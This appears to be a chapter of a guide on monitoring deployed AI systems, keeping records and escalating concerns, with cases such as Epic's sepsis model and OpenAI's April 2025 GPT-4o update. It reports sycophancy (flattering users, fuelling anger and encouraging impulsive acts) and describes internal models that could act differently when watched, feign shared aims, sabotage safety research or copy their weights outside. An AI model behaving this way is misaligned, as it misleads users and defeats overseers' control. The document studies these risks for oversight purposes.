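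Outcomes analysis, a term from banking, compares a model's predictions with what actually happened. For example, a bank that predicted 200 defaults in a group of borrowers counts how many defaulted. If the gap persistently exceeds a threshold the bank has set, the Federal Reserve and other agencies suggest in SR 26-2 that the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Back-testing, which runs a model on past data, is one form of outcomes analysis, and studying outliers is another.

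Although SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, the support firm can still use the method. It could match conversations about overdue bills with the list of households that lost their supply. Only the energy supplier has that list, so the firm needs a contract that entitles it to the data.

Outcomes also arrive late, so *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier substitute. For example, a hospital with a model of 30-day survival would also track how well it predicts survival to day five. The firm might track customers who come back within a week about the same bill. That would give an early warning but miss customers who believed the wrong date and saw no reason to come back.

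Outcomes analysis can also understate a system's accuracy when people act on its predictions. Suppose the energy supplier buys software that flags 100 households as likely to be cut off, and 40 of them would be without intervention. Agents phone all 100 and prevent 30 of the disconnections. The records now show that only 10 of the flagged households lost their supply, so the software seems to have been wrong nine times in ten. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect for hospitals. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that seemed correct was about 65% too low, though the model was as good as before.

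One proposal is to estimate how much harm the interventions prevented and add it to the harm observed, which here gives 10 + 30 = 40. But the supplier would need a sound estimate of how well the phone calls work, and it can't fully test the assumptions behind such an estimate. It could instead get a better estimate by withholding the alerts for a random group of households, but some of those families would then lose their heating.

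### The Epic sepsis model

The choice of outcome can affect whether a system appears to work. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for American hospitals, released a model to warn staff of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%. This measure is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing would achieve 50%.

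The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh and colleagues then tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and got 63%. The model sent alerts for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of them had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis.

Singh attributed the difference to how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis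 was wrong, only that its definition of sepsis was not the useful one. Hospitals wanted to find the patients their doctors had missed, and Epic's figure didn't measure how well the model did this.

The model's performance also depended on where it was used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with results ranging from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in the hospitals that most needed it, those with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

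Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and reported areas under the curve of 82% to 92%. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or receive too many alerts. At the Michigan hospital, the study left out 30% of the patients with sepsis because they fell ill in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model isn't reliable without one.

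Wong and colleagues also describe a bias in the opposite direction from the one in Ansari's simulation. Their definition of sepsis requires an order for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them is more likely to be counted as correct. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan result.

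### Methods of detection and what they miss

Unlike a hospital looking for sepsis, the support firm has to look for uses and harms it can't name in advance, and each available method can miss some of them.

**Drift statistics** measure how far live data have moved from test data. A common one, the population stability index, adds up (live share − test share) × ln(live share / test share) over all categories. If benefits questions were 1% of the test set and are 15% of live traffic, the index for the two categories is

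0.14 × ln(15) + (−0.14) × ln(0.85/0.99) ≈ 0.40,

and analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The calculation is cheap and can run every night. But it needs a category for benefits. If the software files those questions under "billing", the index stays near zero. It also rises every December, when people ask about presents.

**Audited samples** need no such category, because a person reads the conversations, but they are poor at finding rare uses. If 1 conversation in 5,000 concerns medication, an audit of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of including one. The reviewer also has to recognise errors, and in conversations about benefits that requires someone who knows the rules. Rao and colleagues note that correct answers to check against are often late, expensive or missing.

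**Clustering** groups similar conversations without anyone defining the groups beforehand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar topics lie close together, and sorts them into clusters. A model then names each cluster and arranges them in a hierarchy that staff can browse. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the support firm could probably process a month's traffic for around $100.

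In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio, one of its safety tools, because its staff doubted they had thought of every risk. Clio also revealed a network of accounts generating text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that Anthropic's other safety software had been wrongly flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful.

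Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, can't establish what users intend or what they do afterwards, and can't prove that something is absent. Privacy protections make rare behaviour even harder to detect. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from such summaries, explains that Clio drops small clusters, for example those under 50 conversations. At that threshold, a firm with 40 medication questions a month would never see them. For safety work, Anthropic switches this filter off and restricts the results to a few authorised staff, which seems the right compromise for the support firm too.

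**Complaint analysis** finds harms that customers notice. Someone who has been charged twice will complain, but if the assistant wrongly tells a customer that they have no right to heating support, they will usually just not apply. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops added that most people ignore pop-up surveys, and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

**Staged release** gives a new version to a small share of customers first, which limits the damage from unanticipated harms. But 1% of the firm's traffic is only about 460 conversations a week, so a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of not appearing in a week-long trial. Slow harms, such as growing reliance on the assistant, won't appear in a week however many customers get the new version.

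**Bug bounties** are payments to outsiders who report faults. These outsiders are inventive and don't share the engineers' assumptions, so they are good at finding ways to trick the assistant into giving a refund. They are less likely to find the benefits problem, because they aren't behind on their bills and no bounty is offered for finding it.

Clustering plus a monthly audit is probably the best start for a firm of eighty people. The clusters show where use has changed, so the reviewer can read more conversations from unfamiliar clusters than a random sample would include.

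### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these methods when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company missed this behaviour before releasing the update.

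The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The risk was emergent in that sense, but it was hardly unanticipated, since staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it.

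Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, though the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy.

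OpenAI released the model despite its testers' doubts because users had liked it in A/B tests, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared because they measured, among other things, the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had partly trained the model on. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such tests even if it has other faults.

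The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published its fuller account three days later.

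OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It had also learned that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than it had seen a year before, so the same flattery did more harm than it would have done then.

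The promise to block a release on qualitative evidence goes further than the support firm's rule, under which the operations director decides whether a release meets every written criterion. The firm's rule has some merit, because some tester will feel uneasy about almost any release. But the firm could test that concern fairly quickly. It could ask the tester for five conversations in which the new version seems worse, write 200 variations, and have people compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. This would take perhaps two days, while OpenAI's whole episode lasted about five days from first release to full withdrawal.

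### Can anyone monitor for the unknown?

A sceptic might say that all of this is hindsight. OpenAI tests for sycophancy now because it has had a sycophancy problem, and the support firm will add benefits questions to its test set just as customers start asking about something else. Every monitor looks for something specific, so nobody can monitor for a problem they have not imagined. Rao and colleagues report a related worry, the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data are easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be.

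The reply is that a firm can measure how often it is surprised without knowing what the next surprise will be. Suppose a reviewer sorts 1,000 conversations by the kind of request and finds 25 kinds that occur exactly once. By a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next conversation is of a kind not yet seen is about

25 / 1,000 = 2.5%.

If the figure was 1% in the spring, customers are finding new uses faster than the firm is learning about them, so it should audit more often.

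Two reviewers can also estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose they separately search the same conversations for unplanned uses, and the first finds 12 and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's list, so their 10 are probably about half of all the unplanned uses, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

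These estimates rest on assumptions that are least reliable for the most dangerous risks. Two reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so they agree too often and the estimate of what they missed is too low. The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely the reviewer divides requests into categories, and it applies only while customers behave as they did during the sample. Neither method detects harm outside the conversation. A frontier developer's model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being watched, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring.

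No statistic will describe the next problem, but the firm can still act on it. OpenAI withdrew its update within days without having a metric for what was wrong. The larger difficulty is that a measure of surprise counts every novelty equally. A question about mixing a supplement with a blood thinner would be one of the 25 requests that occurred once, alongside a question about gift wrapping, and the firm would need a person to read both and recognise that the first involves a potentially fatal risk.

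## Monitoring staff and records

At the support firm, a monitoring analyst reads both questions. The analyst has to recognize that the question about the supplement is dangerous, record it where others will find it, and know who must act on it. If the firm leaves this work to whoever has time, staff will do it in quiet months and stop when they are busy preparing for a launch.

### Who does the monitoring

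Every system needs one named owner, just as the firm has one accountable executive. The head of product owns the assistant, and the analyst reads samples of its conversations and follows up on anything odd. The analyst should report to the head of risk, because the head of product has an incentive to protect the release.

A user-support liaison collects complaints and talks to the agents at the forty client businesses, who otherwise have no particular reason to tell the firm what they see. An on-call responder can switch off a feature or restore the previous version at any hour. The assistant runs 168 hours a week and the office is open for 40, so if faults start at random times, about three-quarters of them start outside office hours. Six engineers could cover the on-call role by taking turns, a week each.

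According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), frontier developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must allocate four responsibilities: support and monitoring, risk oversight, ownership, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

How many people is enough? CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management, tells providers to consider staff, their knowledge and their time, but contains no headcount. The support firm can estimate its own from the workload:

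| Monthly task | Volume | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 1,000 conversations | 2 minutes | 33 |
| Conversations about disconnection | 400 | 3 minutes | 20 |
| Complaints | 200 | 6 minutes | 20 |
| Following up odd findings | 5 | 6 hours | 30 |
| Reviewing clusters and updating records | | | 17 |

The total is 120 hours. An employee who works 220 days a year has about 147 hours a month, so the firm needs roughly four-fifths of a full-time post. It should split the work between two people so that monitoring doesn't stop when one of them is on holiday.

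The workloads in these rows grow at different rates. If traffic rose fiftyfold, the audit could still take 33 hours, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on total traffic. Complaints would probably rise to about 10,000 a month, which would take 1,000 hours, or seven people, to handle. The number of odd findings is the hardest to predict. The age of the oldest unreviewed finding is a better sign that the team is too small.

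A system's owner may also leave the firm. Suppose the engineer who owns the meeting summariser resigns in June. The tool keeps working, so nobody notices that it has no owner until the autumn, when the firm discovers that caseworkers have been deciding claims from its summaries. To prevent this, the firm could transfer ownership to the engineer's manager on the day of the resignation and require a successor before the engineer's last working day. The successor would go through the open risks with the engineer and sign for each one. The engineer would also describe any worries about the system that nobody has written down. Once a month, someone can spend a few minutes comparing the list of owners with the payroll to find any departures that were missed.

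### What each record is for

| Record | What staff can find out from it | When the support firm would need it |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Which AI systems the firm runs, who owns them and what they depend on | The frontier developer reports a fault in the model that both the assistant and the summariser use |
| Risk register | What could go wrong, who is dealing with it and how far they have got | The directors ask which risks are still open |
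| Risk management file | Why the firm judged one system safe enough | A new head of risk asks why disconnection questions go to a person |
| Test results | How a version performed before release, and on which cases | An error appears and the engineers want to know whether it is new |
| Logs | What the system did in a particular conversation | A customer disputes what the assistant told them |
| Change record | What changed, when, and who approved it | Complaints double on a Tuesday |
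| Post-market monitoring plan | What the firm checks after release, how often, and which results oblige it to act | The analyst finds 34 errors where the firm expected 20 |

The register, which people often confuse with the risk management file, covers all of the firm's systems and changes every week. The file covers one system and records its hazards, criteria, controls and the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

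In its playbook, NIST describes an inventory as an organised database that may include system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and contact details for the people responsible. Staff should be able to use it to find out quickly when a model was last updated, or how many users the organisation's models affect. NIST also suggests documenting each system's business justification, its assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives the organisation considered. The record of alternatives is useful when someone later asks, for example, why the energy supplier's assistant answered benefits questions when a link would have been enough. Firms will be tempted to omit this record because the choice seems obvious by the time anyone writes the document.

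### One register entry from signal to closure

A complete entry for the assistant's wrong answers about state benefits might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | R-31: wrong answers about state benefits |
| System and owner | Support assistant on the energy supplier's site; head of product |
| First signal | 20 May: the monthly audit found 18 wrong answers in 150 conversations about benefits |
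| Earlier signs | The first customer asked on 1 March. Two customers complained in April, and the liaison filed both complaints under "billing" |
| Possible harm | A household wrongly concludes that it has no claim and doesn't apply |
| Size | About 360 wrong answers a month (95% interval 230 to 550). We don't know how many people acted on them |
| Severity | Serious but not severe, because the household can still apply later |
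| Cause | The intended purpose excludes benefits, but nothing stopped the assistant from answering. The test set had almost no such questions |
| Tier | 20 May: the head of risk moved benefits answers to tier 3 |
| Control | 22 May: engineers replaced the answers with a fixed message that links to the government's calculator and an advice centre |
| Remedy | 5 June: the supplier wrote to the customers in all 4,800 benefits conversations since 1 March. About 580 of those conversations probably contained a wrong answer |
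| Other systems | 9 June: the analyst found benefits questions on the bank's site too, and engineers added the message there |
| Check | 26 June: the analyst read 240 new benefits conversations and found one wrong answer, to a question the software had failed to recognise. The 95% upper limit is 2% |
| Residual risk | Probably about a dozen wrong answers a month, at most 60. The operations director accepted this on 30 June |
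| Closure | 1 July: the head of risk closed the entry. Reopen it if an audit finds an error rate above 2% on benefits questions |

The engineers had a fix after two days, but the entry stayed open for another forty days because a new message on the screen wasn't evidence that customers were getting the right information. The head of product also couldn't close the entry alone.

The line on severity is the most debatable. A household can apply later, but by then it may have lost a winter's support. If the directors counted that as severe, their limit of one severe harm per million conversations would allow one every five months. A dozen wrong answers a month would almost certainly exceed that limit, and the entry would have to stay open.

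The remedy depended on the logs, because if the firm had deleted them after 30 days, it could have traced only about 3,000 of the 4,800 conversations. But people tell the assistant about their debts and illnesses, so keeping everything forever would create a new risk. The firm might keep the full text for six months, and after that only the date, topic and software version.

### Articles 17 and 72 after the amendment

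The AI Act doesn't require the firm to keep these records for its assistant, but from December 2027 it will require them for the benefits screener, which is a high-risk system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the wording.

Under Article 17, the provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system and document it in written policies, procedures and instructions. The system must cover at least thirteen subjects, including design, testing, data, record-keeping, risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. It must also include an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. A bank can meet all of Article 17 except the requirements on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting by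 following the governance rules of financial law.

The provider may scale all this to its size. The amended article specifically mentions small and medium-sized firms, start-ups and "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger than medium-sized firms. A firm with eighty employees can therefore have a shorter manual than a multinational, but it must still provide the rigour and protection the Act requires.

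The provider has to keep its technical and quality documents for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for logs is six months. An investigator in 2030 could read how the firm tested its screener in 2027 but find no record of how the screener handled a particular family's claim in 2028. Six months is probably too short for a system that affects people's rent, since an appeal can easily take longer.

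Article 72 covers monitoring after release. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider follows a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

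The original Act required the Commission to adopt binding rules with a template for this plan by February 2026. The amendment instead requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for the screener. The support firm would be unwise to wait for the template, because it needs the city's agreement to share data such as which rejections claimants overturned on appeal, and contracts with cities take time.

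### What EN 18286 adds

The European standard for these quality management systems is EN 18286, which came out in 2026. In CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standards bodies write that it "changes everything". That is generous, since much of the October 2025 draft turns duties already in the Act into procedures that an auditor can check. The final wording may differ, but several of the draft's additions would help the support firm:

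- The provider reviews unintended changes as well as planned ones. This would cover an update to the licensed model that alters the screener's recommendations.
- It monitors its suppliers and periodically re-evaluates them.
- It defines in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which could be a single event, several events in a set period or a gradual shift.
- It has a procedure for new and emerging risks.
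- If it can't monitor the system without the deployer's help, it puts the necessary monitoring requirements in the instructions for use.
- After a fault, it looks for similar faults elsewhere and checks that the correction worked.

CEN-CENELEC define "quality" in the draft standard as compliance with regulation, and note that ISO 9001, the general quality standard, also includes customers' expectations. A provider could therefore meet the draft standard with a screener that caseworkers find slow and irritating, even though irritated caseworkers are more likely to stop reading the files.

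A European standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated two days later, lists EN 18286 as the only standard cited so far and the rest as still in development.

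The presumption covers only the quality management requirements, because those are the ones EN 18286 corresponds to. If the screener wrongly rejects valid claims, the firm can't cite EN 18286 to defend the screener's accuracy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give the firm any presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised European standard.

### AI that the provider uses itself

Post-market monitoring starts when a system reaches the market or enters service. Before that, the Act largely exempts research and testing, but not tests in real-world conditions. During that time, a provider's staff may already be using the system every day. They don't file complaints as customers do, no deployer sends reports, and the people best placed to notice a fault are often those who built the system and want it to work.

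The gap matters most at frontier developers. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. The guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) explains why internal models can be riskier than public ones. They are usually more capable, and staff may use versions without the normal safety filters. They may also have access to the company's code, security controls and training systems, so a model that misbehaved could sabotage safety research or copy its own weights to an outside computer.

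California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report on that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws mostly let developers decide what these descriptions and reports contain. The guide is more demanding. If an internal system poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, and the existing safety case no longer holds, the guide recommends that the developer send the regulator a new or updated one within 14 days. A quarterly report covers the combined effect of many small changes.

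Each safety case should cover misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders. For both, Delaney and colleagues borrow the detective's questions about means, motive and opportunity:

| | Question about the model | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could it do serious harm without anyone noticing? | The share of programming tasks it can solve in the company's own code |
| Motive | Would it try? | Its behaviour in tests where it seems to have an unwatched chance to act against the developer |
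| Opportunity | Would it get the chance? | Its permissions, and the results of attempts to get round the monitoring |

Arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm weaken as models improve. Controls that limit its opportunity to do so can fail in unforeseen ways, so developers need to keep trying to break them. According to the guide, motive will probably matter most in the long run, though it is hard to measure because a model may only pretend to share its developer's aims. The guide recommends that developers state the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. Details of the defences against insiders go to the regulator in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could exploit that information.

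The guide has two weak points. Its 14-day deadline could have let a third of Mythos Preview's six weeks pass before a regulator saw the safety case, so the developer's own review has to come first. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before it let staff use that model. The guide's test is also only whether internal use adds meaningfully to the risk from public AI systems, so as public systems become more dangerous, a more dangerous internal model could still pass.

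The support firm needs much less. Its inventory should include its programmers' coding tool and any unreleased version of the assistant. Each quarter, the head of risk could write half a page on which of these can read customer data or change live software.

### Paperwork and live records

These records may still go unread. Equifax had risk registers before its data breach, and Uber rarely watched its recordings of inattentive drivers. A long register may even do harm if it reassures directors who would otherwise have asked questions. Staff also have a reason to write entries vaguely if they fear that a court will read them.

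Yet the same kind of material can be very useful after an accident. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash almost moment by moment because the car had recorded what its system detected, and they found faults in Uber's decisions as well as the driver's. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A firm that can't identify and restore the version that was running will struggle to investigate.

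The objection is therefore weak against logs and change records, which software can produce automatically and which nobody has to read until something goes wrong. It is much stronger against the register, which can prevent harm only if people use it beforehand. The firm, or its outside auditor, can test whether they do:

- **Trace an answer.** Pick a conversation from four months ago and give the analyst an hour to find out which version produced it, which tests that version had passed and who approved it.
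- **Start from the surprises.** Take the last ten problems and count how many were in the register beforehand. If none were, staff are recording the wrong risks. If all were, they are recording risks without reducing them.
- **Look for decisions.** Find a release in the past six months that somebody changed or delayed because of an entry.
- **Ask the owners.** Each should be able to name their worst open risk and its next deadline without looking it up.
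- **Check the dates.** If staff made most of the year's edits in the week before the audit, they are keeping the register for the auditor.

If a record keeps failing and no law or contract requires it, the firm should drop it. Spending ten fewer hours a month on forms would let the analyst read another 300 conversations.

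## Escalation: getting a concern to someone who can act

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, within a set time. The analyst's extra reading doesn't protect anyone if a dangerous answer it finds is left waiting in a queue. Escalation is hardest when the first person to see the problem works for another company, like the agent at a client business who noticed customers asking about medication.

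### From observation to feedback

Suppose a shop that sells food supplements uses the assistant. At 16:10 on a Friday, one of the shop's agents reads a conversation in which the assistant told a customer that a supplement is safe to take with a blood thinner. The concern should go through six steps:

1. **Observation.** The agent copies the whole conversation. A summary such as "odd health answer" would leave out the blood thinner.
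2. **Report.** They send it to the support firm through a button in the chat window. The form asks what they saw and whether anyone could get hurt before Monday. It doesn't ask for the cause, which they can't know.
3. **Triage.** The firm's on-call responder reads the report at 16:20 and checks whether the harm could happen before the office reopens.
4. **Severity grade.** The responder grades the report by its worst plausible outcome. Nobody has come to harm as far as the firm knows, but the combination could cause fatal bleeding, so this is grade 1.
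5. **Decision.** At 16:25 the responder switches off health answers, and the assistant starts referring customers to a pharmacist. The operations director then asks the shop to phone the customer.
6. **Feedback.** On Monday the firm's user-support liaison tells the agent what happened.

Firms tend to skip the last step, replying to the agent who reported the concern, because the danger has passed. But an agent who hears nothing will probably assume that nobody read the report, and may not send the next one.

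The firm could use this scale:

| Grade | Example | First action within | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Advice that could kill or seriously injure someone | 15 minutes | On-call responder pauses the feature; operations director decides the rest within an hour |
| 2, severe | A household is about to lose its heating | 4 hours | Operations director |
| 3, serious | Wrong answers about state benefits | 2 working days | Head of product, once the head of risk has confirmed the grade |
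| 4, minor | A €12 refund error | 10 working days | Monitoring analyst |

The time limit for a decision starts when the report arrives, even if nobody opens it. If the deadline passes without a decision, the software sends the report to the next person up, and finally to the outside director. Anyone can raise a report's grade, but only the head of risk can lower it, because the people who have to do the work will often think it is less urgent.

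NIST's *Govern*, the part of its playbook on policies and responsibilities, suggests that organisations name the staff who respond to incidents and test their response plans. It adds that smaller organisations can use such plans even without a full governance programme. The support firm could test its response by having the head of risk send a fake grade 1 report at three on a Sunday morning, twice a year, and time how long staff take to respond.

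### Who may stop the system

The on-call responder switched off health answers without asking permission. A policy should give responders the power to do this in writing, because an engineer alone on a Friday evening will otherwise worry about the sales director's reaction.

The harm from a mistaken pause depends on how much it stops. At 40 medication questions a month, switching off health answers for a weekend affects about three customers. Switching off the whole assistant affects about 13,000 conversations, some with people who need help urgently. The responder and the head of risk could therefore each pause any single feature for any safety reason, but the whole assistant only for a grade 1 report, and they would have to tell the operations director immediately. Only the head of risk can switch a feature back on, after checking the fix. If the head of risk ordered the pause, the operations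 director decides instead.

The firm should also promise not to punish anyone for an unnecessary pause made in good faith. Responders who use the power properly will sometimes make an unnecessary pause, so a year without one may mean that they wait too long.

### Four channels

Some concerns need a quick response, some need confidentiality, and some must not reach the person they are about, so a single inbox may not suit them all, even though it would be easy to remember.

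An **operational incident** is a fault that is causing harm or could do so soon. It goes to the on-call responder, who needs to know what is happening but not who is to blame.

A **near miss** could have caused harm but didn't. The support firm first estimated that the assistant gave four households a month the wrong date for paying an overdue bill, and that one of them lost its supply. The other three were near misses with the same cause, so a firm that studies only the disconnections ignores three-quarters of its evidence. The analyst can collect near misses and review them monthly, without naming the staff involved.

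A **breach of the policy** is a failure to follow the firm's own rules, even if it hurts nobody. If the head of product releases a version during a hold, the report has to go to someone outside that person's chain of command.

**Disclosure to authorities** includes legally required reports and calls to the police about a threat to someone's life. One named person, with a deputy, should be responsible for these. The firm also has to tell staff that they don't need its permission to exercise their own legal right to contact a regulator.

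One event can belong in several channels. If a tester had warned about the blood thinner before release and a manager had deleted the warning, the Friday report would be an incident and deleting the warning would be a breach. The responder should deal with the incident without waiting for an investigation of the breach.

### Reporting breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a separate policy for the third channel, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the current version to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The update added more reporting channels and a way to inquire informally.

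An informal inquiry suits an employee who isn't sure whether something is a breach. Suppose a researcher learns that a team ran a required evaluation on an earlier version of a model. They can ask, without accusing anyone, whether the policy allows this. A formal report alleges a breach, and the company has to track and investigate it. Informal inquiries should bring in doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves, but they also give a manager a chance to talk someone out of a valid complaint. Anthropic could guard against this by recording the inquiries and telling the board how many became formal reports.

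Staff can report anonymously through a hotline. An outside company, NAVEX, provides the tool, according to an analysis of the policy by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Anonymity is limited in a small team. If four people knew about the evaluation, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but reports about the officer go through a different channel. The board receives quarterly updates, so it can notice when complaints about one team accumulate.

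The policy prohibits retaliation, but a ban works much better against dismissal than against subtler punishments, such as leaving someone out of meetings. A company can partly check for these by comparing the pay, promotions and departures of employees who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues a year after the report. If few employees have raised concerns, the comparison will detect only large differences.

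AIWI's main criticism is that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other illegal conduct and misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. It also leaves a gap for an engineer who might think a model dangerous even though the company has met every commitment, because that concern isn't a report of a breach.

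OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, covers a wider range of concerns, including breaches of the law and company policies. It also bans retaliation and provides an anonymous hotline. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs staff to this policy if they suspect a violation of the framework. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published it after the press exposed restrictive non-disparagement clauses in its agreements with departing staff.

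Google DeepMind was one of the other six. Its staff come under Google's public code of conduct, which bans retaliation and lets people raise concerns anonymously. The code is general, covering anything from bribery to harassment, so it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a late safety test breaches the Frontier Safety Framework.

### Why people stay silent

Staff who have practised on planted errors will probably notice more problems, but they may still not report them. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for example as troublemakers. About a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment.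 The sample was small, but the answers suggest that a ban on retaliation deals with only one of several reasons for silence. Feedback deals with another by showing staff that reports lead to changes.

A low number of reports can be a bad sign. In a study of eight hospital nursing units published in 1996, Amy Edmondson expected better-run units to make fewer medication errors. Instead, units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, and the rates differed about tenfold between units. Edmondson concluded that people in the better units were probably more willing to admit mistakes. She later used the term "psychological safety" for a shared belief that a team is safe for taking risks such as admitting an error. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but a manager who rewarded the unit with the fewest recorded errors might well have been rewarding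 staff for not reporting them.

The support firm can tell the two explanations apart because its monthly audit doesn't depend on staff reports. If reports double while the audit finds the same error rate, staff are probably speaking up more. If both double, the assistant has probably got worse.

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses, and it began after one airline's warning did not reach another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

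The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The programme has received more than two million reports.

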